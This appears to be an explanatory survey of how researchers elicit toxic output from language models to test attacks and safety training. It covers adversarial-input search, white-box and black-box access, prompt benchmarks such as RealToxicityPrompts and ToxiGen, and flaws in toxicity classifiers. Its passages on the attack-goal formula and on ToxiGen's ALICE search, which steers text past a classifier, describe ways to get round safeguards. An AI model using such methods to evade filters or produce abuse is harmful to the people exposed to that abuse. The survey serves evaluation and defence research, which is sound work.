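# Eliciting toxic output from language models as a test of adversarial attacks and defences

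## What toxic output is and why it serves as a test of attacks

Language models are programs that generate text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. Developers train most chatbots to avoid insults, threats, hate speech and other abusive language, which researchers call toxicity. An attack is a deliberate attempt to make a model produce text that its training should prevent, and toxic text is a common target. In a typical test, a researcher gives a model a set of inputs and uses a program to classify each output as toxic or not. The researcher then uses the number of toxic outputs as evidence that the model is seldom abusive or that the attack gets past its training.

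### How a language model generates text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the program picks a special end token or the text reaches a fixed length. The starting text is the prompt, and the added text is the continuation. After the prompt "The weather today is", a model might give "sunny" a probability of 0.2, "cold" a probability of 0.1 and most other tokens far less.

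*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) writes the probability of the token x_t at position t, given the prompt c and all the tokens before it, as p(x_t | x_1:t−1, c). Multiplying these probabilities over all positions gives the probability of the whole continuation. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the opening words of a continuation strongly influence the rest.

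Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same continuation every time. Under random sampling, it draws each token according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can give a polite continuation on one run and a rude one on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0 the program decodes greedily, and at higher values it picks improbable tokens more often.

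A chatbot is a language model that continues a conversation laid out in a fixed format. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual format. The chat application puts one marker before each user message and another before each model message, and joins the whole conversation into a single prompt. After the user's latest message, it adds the marker that opens the model's turn, and the model continues from there. Users can type whatever they like in their own messages, but they cannot change the markers or the earlier conversation. This restriction makes attacks harder, because an attacker who controls the tokens right before the continuation has a much easier task.

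A developer can train a model to converse without training it to avoid abuse. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet. Some of that text is abusive, and the model learns to reproduce it too. A model with no further training or filter against toxic output is an undefended model. Developers produce a safety-tuned model by training it further, often on example instructions with good answers (instruction tuning) or on human judgements about which of several answers is better (reinforcement learning from human feedback). This lowers the probability of toxic continuations but doesn't remove the words from the vocabulary, so an attacker can hope to find an input that makes the model produce them.

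### What counts as toxic

Most of this research uses a definition from the moderation of online comments. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, defines toxicity in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make somebody leave the conversation. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) applies the same definition to the output of models, but notes that judgements of toxicity depend on the raters, their cultural background and the context they infer. Toxicity is broader than hate speech, which attacks people for characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. Toxic output is only one kind of harmful output, since a politely worded recipe for a poison is harmful but not toxic.

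Context can change whether a sentence counts as toxic. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a Wikipedia editor who writes "Great argument!". Alone, the comment is praise, but the editor was replying to someone who had just called another person stupid, so it may well be sarcastic. In an example of the opposite effect, an editor asks how readers might misinterpret a flame drawn on a gay pride emblem, and spells out the hostile readings. Raters who saw only this question took it for abuse, while raters who also saw the preceding comment did not.

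Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, conclude from such cases that toxicity is a property of an event rather than of a text. In a toxic event, an audience perceives a breach of its norms and suffers stress as a result. A hostile message in Chinese would score low if sent to someone who reads no Chinese and high if sent to someone who does. Taken literally, this definition implies that little toxicity occurs in most tests of language models, where one program writes the text, another scores it and perhaps nobody reads it. But Berezin and colleagues accept that a program judging text alone can estimate how strongly the text would break the norms of an assumed audience, provided that researchers state the assumption. It is reasonable to read the toxicity figures in this field as estimates of this kind.

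### From human judgement to a score

Researchers usually start with human ratings and use a voting rule to label each text as toxic or not. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026), for instance, counts a news comment as toxic when at least half of its raters call it toxic or very toxic. Human rating is slow and costs money, so researchers do most of the rating with a toxicity classifier, a program trained on rated examples to score new text.

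The best-known classifier is Perspective API, which Jigsaw has offered for free since 2017. It takes a short text without its context and returns a score between 0 and 1. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the tool, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw will keep the service active until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

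A text counts as toxic when its score exceeds a chosen threshold. In the comment software described in Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, the default threshold is 0.8. When a comment scores higher, the software warns the writer and offers a chance to revise it. If the revised comment still scores above 0.8, the software holds it for a human moderator. Researchers have no common threshold, and Hartmann and colleagues note that studies often don't report the one they used. Two studies can therefore score the same texts with the same classifier and report different amounts of toxicity. Classifiers also make plain mistakes. One language model that Yue and Vance used as a labeller marked "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic.

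### Adversarial inputs and the attacker's access

An adversarial input is one designed to make a model behave wrongly. The idea comes from image recognition, where a tiny change to a picture can make a program name the wrong object. For language models, the input is a prompt or part of one, and the wrong behaviour is an output that the developer wanted to prevent. Some adversarial prompts are readable, such as a story that asks the model to play an offensive character. Others come from a mathematical search and look like random strings of word fragments. Carlini and colleagues don't try to keep their inputs meaningful, because they only want to know whether a working input exists.

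How an attacker can search depends on the attacker's access. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), distinguishes attacks by how much the attacker knows:

- In a white-box attack the attacker knows the system fully. For a language model this includes its weights, the numbers that training has set. With the weights an attacker can compute gradients, which indicate how a change in the input would raise or lower the probability of a given output.
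- In a black-box attack the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the system, but may be able to send inputs and read the outputs, as any customer of a commercial chatbot can.

Gray-box attacks fall between these, for example when an attacker knows a model's design but not its weights. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical, since they need only the interface that ordinary users have. White-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions about the attacker, and researchers run them mainly to test a system against the strongest opponent.

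### The attack goal as a formula

Carlini and colleagues state the goal of a toxicity attack in a short formula. Gen(X) is the text that the model generates from the input X. The function isToxic returns true if a text is toxic and false if it is not. The attack succeeds when it finds an X for which

isToxic(Gen(X)) = true.

This version suits a model that always gives the same output for the same input, and Carlini and colleagues set the temperature to 0 in their experiments to make their models behave that way. Under random sampling an input may lead to toxic text on some runs only, so the condition becomes

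Pr[isToxic(Gen(X))] > ε,

where Pr stands for probability and ε is a number above zero. With ε = 0.01, an input counts as a success if the model turns toxic on more than one run in a hundred, on average. The choice of ε is not a formality. A model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every possible text some probability, however minute, so with ε = 0 practically any input would count as a successful attack.

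In a chat, the attacker writes only part of the prompt, X, so the formula contains Gen(P_pre ‖ X ‖ P_post), where ‖ joins pieces of text. P_pre is everything before the attacker's words, such as the earlier conversation, and P_post is everything after them, including the marker that opens the model's turn.

Checking the formula for every candidate input would be slow, because the model would have to generate a long response token by token each time. Carlini and colleagues therefore use a simpler goal for the search, a response that begins with a chosen target string. They can compute the probability of that string with a single run of the model. This goal is also narrower, because a model can be abusive in many ways and the search covers only one.

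Researchers summarise many attacks in one number, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that get output the study counts as toxic or harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call whatever decides on success the judge, which can be a person, a classifier or a list of words. They also point out that an "attempt" usually means a goal, such as one harmful request, and that studies differ in how many tries they allow for each goal. If a single response has a probability p of being toxic, the probability of at least one toxic response in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01, the same model and prompt have a success rate of 1% if the attacker gets one try and about 98% if the attacker gets 392. Readers therefore learn very little from a success rate reported without the number of tries.

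### Average case and worst case

Researchers use toxic outputs to measure how often a model produces toxic text in ordinary use (the average case) and to test whether any input can make it do so (the worst case).

The average case and the worst case are both based on query risk, which Angell and colleagues define as the probability that the model's response to a given prompt is harmful. With toxicity as the harm, this is Pr[isToxic(Gen(X))]. The average case is the mean query risk over the prompts people send, each weighted by how often it occurs. The worst case is the highest query risk of any input an attacker could submit. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a model is polite on every prompt except one nonsense string that no ordinary user would type, and this string always produces abuse. The model's average risk is practically zero, but its worst-case risk is 1.

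The average case matters to a company with millions of customers even if nobody attacks its model. Angell and colleagues calculate that a model answering a million queries a day, with a one-in-a-million risk of harmful output on each, will produce one harmful output a day on average. To estimate such a risk, a researcher needs prompts that resemble real use and enough responses to each. Prompts chosen to provoke harmful output would make the estimate far too high.

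Finding a model's worst-case behaviour requires a search. Carlini and colleagues compare this to testing a self-driving car in the most adverse situations imaginable, which is worth doing even if no one expects an attacker to cause a crash. They mostly have no particular attacker in mind and use attacks to measure the limits of safety training. One successful input shows that the training can fail, but a search that finds none shows much less, because it may have been too weak to find an input that exists.

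### Why toxicity became the goal

An attacker could also aim for other outputs, such as dangerous instructions or private data from a model's training text. The practical reason Carlini and colleagues give for choosing toxicity is that a program can check for it fairly easily, at least approximately. It takes an expert to judge whether instructions for making a weapon would work, but a computer can search thousands of responses for a swear word within seconds.

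In the experiments by Carlini and colleagues, isToxic only checks whether the output contains chosen words, a definition they call "extremely simplistic". It counts a response as toxic even if the model quotes a listed word in order to condemn it, and it misses cruel remarks that contain none of the listed words.

Chouldechova and colleagues warn that success criteria can be precise but worthless, such as a rule that calls any response harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus". A list of swear words is open to some of the same criticism, but it is more useful for testing attacks because developers train models to avoid abuse and don't train them to avoid "hibiscus". An attack that makes a safety-tuned model write a chosen curse has therefore got past that training, whether or not the result would offend anyone.

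## Fixed prompt sets and how often models turn toxic on them

The simplest test of toxic output gives every model the same list of prompts and counts the toxic continuations. This is barely an attack, because nobody searches for prompts that work, but it provides a baseline for judging attacks. An attack proves very little if the model already gives toxic responses to half of all polite prompts.

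### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) compiled *RealToxicityPrompts*, which became the standard prompt set. It contains about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. They used Perspective API to score sentences for toxicity in the OpenWebText Corpus, about eight million English web documents that Reddit users had linked to. They then drew 25,000 sentences from each of four score bands: 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 to 1. A plain random sample would have contained few toxic sentences, because most online text is harmless.

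They then cut every sentence in half and used the first half as the prompt. The second half shows how the human writer continued. The prompts average about 12 tokens and resemble the unfinished sentences that autocomplete software completes for users.

Gehman and colleagues also scored the two halves of each sentence separately and called a prompt toxic if it scored at least 0.5. Half of the full sentences reach that score, but only 21,744 prompts do, while 77,272 don't. Usually only one half of a sentence is toxic, so many prompts stop just before the insult. At least a third of the "non-toxic" prompts must therefore be openings of sentences that scored as toxic in full. These prompts contain no abuse themselves, but they aren't a fair sample of harmless writing.

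### From many scores to one

For each prompt, a researcher samples k continuations and scores each of them. Three summaries of the scores are common:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the k continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among the k.
- Toxic fraction is the share of all continuations that are toxic.

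If P is the set of prompts, |P| their number and s(p, i) the score of continuation i of prompt p, the first of these is

expected maximum toxicity = (1/|P|) Σ_p max_i s(p, i).

The toxicity probability replaces each maximum with 1 if it reaches a threshold, usually 0.5, and with 0 otherwise. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) noticed in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that the original paper counts a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic, while the original code does not.

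Suppose a model writes four continuations for each of two prompts. The continuations of the first prompt have toxicity scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, and those of the second have scores of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The maxima are 0.7 and 0.2, so the expected maximum toxicity is their average, 0.45. One of the two prompts led to a toxic continuation, so the toxicity probability is 1/2. One of the eight continuations is toxic, so the toxic fraction is 1/8. It would be accurate to report either that the model turned toxic on half of the prompts or that seven eighths of its continuations were not toxic.

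*Aya Model* (2024), a report on a multilingual model, points out that the first two measures also rise with k. With only two continuations per prompt, the expected maximum toxicity would be 0.32 and the toxicity probability 1/4, averaged over all possible pairs from the scores above. The toxic fraction would still average 1/8.

This matters because the two main protocols use different values of k. Gehman and colleagues took 25 continuations per prompt. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) ran 30 models from 12 organisations through a common set of tests. According to Pozzobon and colleagues, HELM's version of the toxicity test uses 1,000 of the prompts, takes five continuations of each and reports the toxic fraction as its main result. AIMS's *RealToxicityPrompts*, a Stanford page with the responses of HELM's models, therefore describes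 the two sets of results as not directly comparable.

Studies can report very different toxicity figures for the same model. In HELM's results, as Pozzobon and colleagues reprint them, 8.8% of continuations from Ada, a small GPT-3 model, were toxic. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a study of the trustworthiness of GPT models, allowed Ada 25 tries per prompt and reported toxicity probabilities of 30% on non-toxic prompts and 100% on toxic ones. The two studies chose their prompts differently, but much of the gap probably comes from how they counted toxic output.

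Papers also use the same name for different measures. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) uses "toxicity probability" for the average toxicity score over several outputs, expressed as a percentage. In the example with eight continuations, this would be 22%, while the usual definition gives 50%.

### The first results

Gehman and colleagues tested four undefended models. GPT-1 was trained on books, GPT-2 on web pages, and GPT-3 on a mix of web pages, books and Wikipedia. The fourth, CTRL, takes a code for the kind of text to write, and they ran it once with the code for web text and once with the code for Wikipedia. Each continuation was at most 20 tokens long.

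| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL (web) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL (Wikipedia) | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

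Toxic prompts led to more toxic text, as one would expect. More surprisingly, the last column shows that with 25 tries per prompt, the models produced at least one toxic continuation for roughly half of the non-toxic prompts. The share of all continuations that were toxic could be much lower. If every continuation had the same chance of being toxic, a 2.7% chance would be enough to produce GPT-3's 50%.

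Model size made little difference here. GPT-3 has about 1,500 times as many parameters as GPT-1, but its toxicity score was only slightly lower. The Wikipedia code also did little to reduce CTRL's toxicity, although it had clearly reduced it when the model wrote without a prompt. Gehman and colleagues conclude that the prompt can heavily influence toxicity, whatever text a model learned from.

Even without a prompt, given only a marker for the beginning of a text, all five setups reached an expected maximum toxicity above 0.5 within 100 samples. Gehman and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data and found that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training collection scored as toxic. They also found that this collection shares at least 2.3 million documents with the one the prompts came from, so GPT-2's training data probably included some of the test sentences.

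For 1,225 of the prompts, all five setups produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. The harmless-looking ones often contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". Ordinary web text thus contains prompts that can each elicit toxic output from several models, and Gehman and colleagues found them simply by sorting the results.

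Developers soon used the test in their own reports. *OPT* (2022), Meta's report on a model with 175 billion parameters, used 10,000 of the prompts with 25 continuations each. OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than the largest GPT-3 model or Google's PaLM, and all three produced it more often as the prompts became more toxic. The report suggests that unmoderated social media text in the training data caused OPT-175B's higher rate.

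### Implicit hate

The sentences in RealToxicityPrompts were selected by their Perspective API scores, which respond strongly to swear words and slurs. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) targets implicit hate, which demeans a group without using such words. It contains 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half toxic and half benign, and 98.2% of them contain no swear words or slurs.

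GPT-3 wrote all of them. Hartvigsen and colleagues first collected example sentences about each group, with benign ones from news articles and blogs and toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. They showed GPT-3 a handful of examples, and it generated a similar sentence. They added the best results to the examples and repeated the process, which produced one benign and one toxic set of prompts for each group.

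For 14,174 of the statements they added a search against a toxicity classifier. Their method, ALICE, ranks each possible next token by

λ_L log p_LM + λ_C log p_CLF,

where p_LM is the language model's probability for the token and p_CLF is the classifier's probability for a label that the researchers choose. Both weights, λ_L and λ_C, were 0.5. Given a toxic prompt, ALICE favours words that make the classifier more confident that the text is benign. If all goes well, the result is a hateful sentence that the classifier lets through. Sometimes the classifier steers the text so far that it really does become harmless. With a benign prompt the researchers reverse the label and look for harmless sentences that the classifier flags.

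Human raters judged 94.5% of the toxic examples in a test subset of ToxiGen to be hate speech. Hartvigsen and colleagues built the dataset to train and test classifiers, but language model developers began using its statements as prompts. A model can continue a hateful statement with more hate speech that contains no swear words, so the measured toxicity depends on whether the classifier can recognise such speech.

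### Seventeen languages and 62 models

RealToxicityPrompts is entirely in English. Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, used the same method for 17 languages, with 25,000 prompts in each and 425,000 in total. They halved whole documents instead of sentences, so their prompts average about 400 tokens. For nine languages they found too little toxic text, because the makers of their main source had removed pages containing listed obscenities. Jain and colleagues filled these gaps with about 70,000 machine translations.

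They tested 62 models on 5,000 prompts per language, generating ten continuations of up to 512 tokens for each prompt. Their main measure is average toxicity, the mean toxicity score of all continuations. It ranged from 0.078 for a safety-tuned Llama 2 model to 0.328 for Pythia, an undefended model.

Undefended models averaged 0.281. Instruction-tuned models and models tuned on preferences both scored about 0.4 standard deviations lower, and barely differed from each other. Jain and colleagues also compared models that had been preference-tuned on the same data with different algorithms, and found that the choice of algorithm made little difference. They suspect that the choice of preference data matters more.

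Tuning also weakened the correlation between the toxicity of the prompt and the toxicity of the continuation. The correlation was 0.65 in undefended models and below 0.5 in tuned models, where it fell below 0.2 on highly toxic prompts.

Findings on whether larger models are more toxic are mixed. The Pythia models differ in size but share the same training data, which makes them easier to compare. Those with more than a billion parameters were more toxic than the smallest, which has 70 million, but the increase levelled off at about 2.8 billion. Across all undefended models, the correlation between size and toxicity was only 0.015. In the two tuned families that Jain and colleagues examined, toxicity rose and fell with size in opposite patterns, and the differences were small.

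Jain and colleagues report that toxicity increases as the amount of available text in a language decreases. All three multilingual model families they compared wrote highly toxic continuations in Hindi and Czech, and their least toxic ones in Russian and Dutch. The overall trend is modest, though. GPT-3.5-Turbo's average toxicity was 0.197 in languages with plenty of text, 0.207 in the middle group and 0.216 in the group with the least. The largest BLOOMZ model did not follow the trend and scored lowest in the middle group. The smallest BLOOMZ model had the lowest toxicity overall, but it wrote only about 96 characters per continuation, against 524 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and shorter text has less room for toxic content.

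### The same model before and after safety training

The comparison most relevant to attacks is between two versions of the same model. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) gives the percentage of toxic output on ToxiGen prompts for its models before and after they were tuned for chat. It also covers Falcon and MPT, two other openly available model families.

| Model | Toxic output before tuning | Toxic output after tuning |
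|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 21.25% | 0.00% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 26.10% | 0.00% |
| Llama 2, 34 billion | 21.19% | 0.02% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 24.60% | 0.01% |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 14.53% | 7.89% |
| MPT, 7 billion | 22.32% | 16.33% |

Meta deliberately left toxic text in Llama 2's training data, partly so that the models could learn to recognise hate speech, and relied on later tuning to prevent toxic output. On this measure, the tuning removed practically all toxic output. Falcon and MPT were also instruction-tuned but improved much less, so instruction tuning doesn't guarantee a result like Llama 2's.

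OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that GPT-4 produced toxic output 0.73% of the time on RealToxicityPrompts. It compares this rate with that of GPT-3.5, an earlier model that OpenAI had also tuned, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-4's safety training.

Other researchers found smaller improvements than Meta had. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a mixture of prompt sets and found that 9.2% of its output was toxic before tuning and 6.3% after. On one part of the mixture, the chat version did worse, with 15% toxic output against 7% before tuning. For the later 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the overall share fell from 7.8% to 4.1%.

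The discrepancy is even larger in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), which stress-tested four instruction-tuned models, three of them later Llama models, with prompts from ToxiGen. Between 33.7% and 39.5% of their responses were toxic. Meta's models are unlikely to have gone from almost no toxic output to more than a third within two generations, so the choice of prompts and the scoring probably account for most of the gap. The safest comparisons are therefore within a single study that tests a model before and after tuning with the same prompts and classifier. In Meta's figures and in the 2024 study, tuning lowered the overall share of toxic output, but the reduction varied greatly.

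### What developers report now

OpenAI's more recent reports use a different kind of test. Its evaluations hub includes a standard set of requests for disallowed content and a harder "challenge" set. An automatic grader checks whether the model avoided unsafe output, and OpenAI also tests for overrefusal, which means refusing harmless requests. In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared the model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests from real use and from human red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail. OpenAI reports that Astra responded more safely and refused fewer harmless requests.

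These tests suit chatbots better than the old ones did, because chatbot users usually make requests and rarely enter half a sentence for the model to complete. Disallowed content also covers far more than toxicity, including help with fraud or violence. For some developers, the old sets had also stopped being informative. When four versions of a model all score between 0.00% and 0.02%, developers can't use the scores to choose among them. However, outsiders cannot repeat a test whose requests come from private conversations, whereas anyone can download RealToxicityPrompts. OpenAI's practice doesn't establish what Anthropic, Google or Meta now report.

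Academic researchers still use the public sets. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) used about 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts to compare reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. Some of its tests also instructed the models to produce toxic text. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found relatively low toxicity in most of the models it examined, and no substantial difference between open and proprietary ones.

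*TriEval* (2026), which proposes a set of tests that takes fewer resources to run, criticises RealToxicityPrompts for covering older models and depending on Perspective API. The first objection applies more to the 2020 results than to the prompts, which researchers can give to any model. The second is more serious because researchers who rescored the same texts after the API changed got results that differed from the published ones. After the service closes, researchers will need another classifier and new scores for the models they want to compare.

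### Propensity and resistance

A fixed prompt set measures propensity, or how readily a model produces toxic text on known prompts. Scores can be compared between two models, or two versions of one model, if both answer the same prompts under the same protocol. But the scores don't show how toxic a model is on average in ordinary use. Jain and colleagues found that their prompts led to more toxicity than a sample of real conversations between users and chatbots.

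Another problem is that the prompts are public. Liang and colleagues warn that models may have seen test material in training and that researchers know little about how often this happens. A developer could even train a model on the prompts used to test it. The model would then score well on those prompts but might be no safer on others.

Results on a fixed prompt set don't establish resistance to attack, because an attacker can use other prompts. OpenAI gives a similar caution about its own alignment tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

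While developing the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, Meta employed people to look for prompts that led to unsafe responses, which included toxic text but also, for example, bad medical advice. Each person found an average of 1.8 such prompts per hour at first, and 0.45 after several rounds of further training. The finished model scored 0.00% on ToxiGen. The testers had an advantage over any fixed list of prompts because they could read a refusal and try again with different words.

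## How well toxicity scores measure toxicity

Many of the percentages reported for fixed prompt sets depend on which texts Perspective API classifies as toxic. A model can look safe while producing a kind of abuse that the classifier misses, and a safe model looks dangerous if the classifier flags harmless text. The same errors can affect attack success rates.

### What Perspective API's raters judged

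*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) uses interviews, documentation and published code to reconstruct how Jigsaw built the classifier. Jigsaw paid crowdworkers to rate comments, some of them from Wikipedia's discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment without seeing the surrounding conversation. Jigsaw combined each comment's ratings into a single label and trained neural networks to predict that label from the text.

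The workers' instructions defined toxicity more broadly than Jigsaw's published definition. Under the published definition, a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make someone leave the conversation. The instructions described a comment that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave". Hartmann and colleagues point out that the "or" made either condition sufficient. A mildly rude remark that would drive nobody away is therefore toxic under the instructions but not under the published definition. Papers that quote the published definition describe something narrower than what the workers labelled.

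### Why a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance

Jigsaw presents the score as the probability that a reader would perceive a comment as toxic. Its developer documentation, as copied by a user into a GitHub discussion, gives the example of an insult that scores 0.8, which supposedly means that 8 out of 10 people would find it toxic. The score isn't meant to measure severity, so a mild insult that everyone recognises could score higher than a veiled threat that half of readers miss.

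The probabilities can be badly wrong for texts unlike the ones Jigsaw used. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, tested the scores on tweets sent to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into 20 equal bands, drew 50 tweets from each, and gave all 1,000 to five trained raters. For each score, they then estimated the probability that most raters would call a tweet toxic. For a score of about 0.7, this probability was about 0.2. Separate estimates for each rater were also far below Perspective's scores, so the majority rule doesn't explain the gap.

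The share of toxic text in a collection probably explains part of it. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic, and few real collections contain that much abuse. Suppose a score s is exactly right for the balanced dataset, and a new collection has a share π of toxic texts. If toxic and harmless texts each receive the same spread of scores as before, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a text with score s is toxic:

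sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π)).

For s = 0.7, this is 70% if half of the texts are toxic, 21% if a tenth are, and 2% if one in a hundred is. The assumption about the spread of scores rarely holds exactly, but when a safety-tuned model seldom produces abuse, a larger share of its flagged outputs will still be false alarms.

Perspective API was much better at ranking the tweets. In Vidgen and colleagues' sample, a randomly chosen toxic tweet scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 90% of the time. The scores can therefore often show which of two texts is more likely to be toxic, but a score twice as high doesn't mean the text is twice as likely to be toxic.

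Researchers can correct the scores for their own material. Vidgen and colleagues fitted a new curve to 80% of the rated tweets and tested it on the rest, where the Brier score fell from 0.25 to 0.06. This score measures error as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the raters' verdict, counted as 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless. After 1,000 rated tweets, further ratings added little precision, so most studies could collect enough ratings to make this kind of correction.

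Without a correction, results depend heavily on the threshold. Ivan Lewis, one candidate in the study, received two tweets scoring above 0.8 and ten scoring above 0.7.

### How much people agree

A classifier trained on human ratings is limited by how consistent those ratings are. In the election study, five raters with weeks of training read the same 1,000 tweets, but one rated 12 of them toxic and another rated 103.

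Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected if the raters labelled at random, each at their usual rate. Suppose two raters each call 10% of texts toxic. They would agree on 82% of texts by chance alone, mostly by both answering "not toxic". If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44. For the five raters of the election tweets, a version of kappa for more than two people was 0.37.

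Raters usually disagree about toxicity. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), 53% of participants' ratings were "not toxic", 39% were slightly or moderately toxic, and 8% were very or extremely toxic. Participants disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments. Even when they all found a comment toxic, they could disagree about whether it was a threat or an insult.

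Some of the disagreement is related to the raters' backgrounds. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examines how people's identities and beliefs influence what they consider toxic. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* compared raters by gender, age and political orientation, and found that the proportion of toxic judgements could differ greatly between groups. A majority vote hides such differences. If three raters find a sentence harmless and the two who belong to the group it mentions find it hateful, the label is "not toxic".

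### Text without its context

In tests of language models, the missing context is usually the prompt. Under the standard protocol for RealToxicityPrompts, researchers score only the continuation. If a prompt asks whether the members of some group deserve to suffer and the model answers "Yes, every one of them," the classifier receives only those five words, which are harmless on their own, and can miss the toxicity. The classifier can also make the opposite error and score a response as toxic when the model repeats an insult to explain why it is offensive.

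The classifier could also miss the end of a long answer. Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and many chatbot responses are longer than that. This limit is not in Jigsaw's documentation.

Giving a classifier the whole conversation won't necessarily help. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and Androutsopoulos (2021), in *Context Sensitivity Estimation in Toxicity Detection*, note that current datasets contain few posts whose toxicity depends on the conversation. A classifier trained on these datasets learns to ignore context even when given it. In the study of raters' gender, age and politics, however, people judged more texts toxic when they could see the context.

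### The same texts, scored again

Jigsaw retrained Perspective API from time to time, often without telling its users. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring texts that other researchers had published with the original scores.

In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, whose original scores dated from 2020. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, which they call a 49% reduction, though the two counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. The change was greatest at the top of the scale. Gehman and colleagues had chosen 25,000 full sentences with scores of at least 0.75, but after rescoring only 5,228 scored that high.

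Many of the new scores were clearly better. The toxicity score for the prompt "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 in 2020 to 0.11 by 2023, and the score for a question about developing internet-connected devices fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Prompts with foreign names or words such as "black" and "white" tended to lose their toxic label, while some prompts with inventive obscenities gained one. The original dataset therefore overstated how many of its prompts were toxic, at least by the standards of the later classifier.

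Even an improved classifier gives misleading results when researchers mix its scores with older ones. Many studies scored their models' continuations with the current version of the classifier but used the older, published scores to sort prompts into toxic and non-toxic. The "toxic" group then included thousands of harmless prompts, which made models look safer on toxic prompts than they were. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well, the measured toxicity rose again.

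Rescoring also changed how models ranked. HELM's public results covered 37 models, and its maintainers had scored each model when they added it. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the continuations in April 2023, less than a year after the first results. Thirteen models got a different toxic fraction and 24 changed rank. One of OpenAI's models, text-curie-001, rose from 35th place to 23rd (first is least toxic). It moved that far because many models had similar results, even though its toxic fraction fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%.

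The same problem affected research on reducing toxicity. The developers of a method called UDDIA compared it with earlier methods, whose scores they took from an older paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods at once, UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but the older methods' scores fell too. UDDIA compared less favourably with them than it had in its own paper, published only months before, because the original comparison partly reflected a difference between two versions of the classifier.

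Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their models' outputs with the date they were scored, and to rescore older outputs before any comparison. For a running comparison like HELM, they suggest keeping a fixed set of texts and rescoring it whenever a new model is added. If those scores change, the older models' outputs need rescoring too.

### Mismatched concepts and biased scores

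Hartmann and colleagues sorted the 241 papers in their review by how they used Perspective API. Of these, 83 compared other classifiers with it, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data, and 18 critiqued the tool itself.

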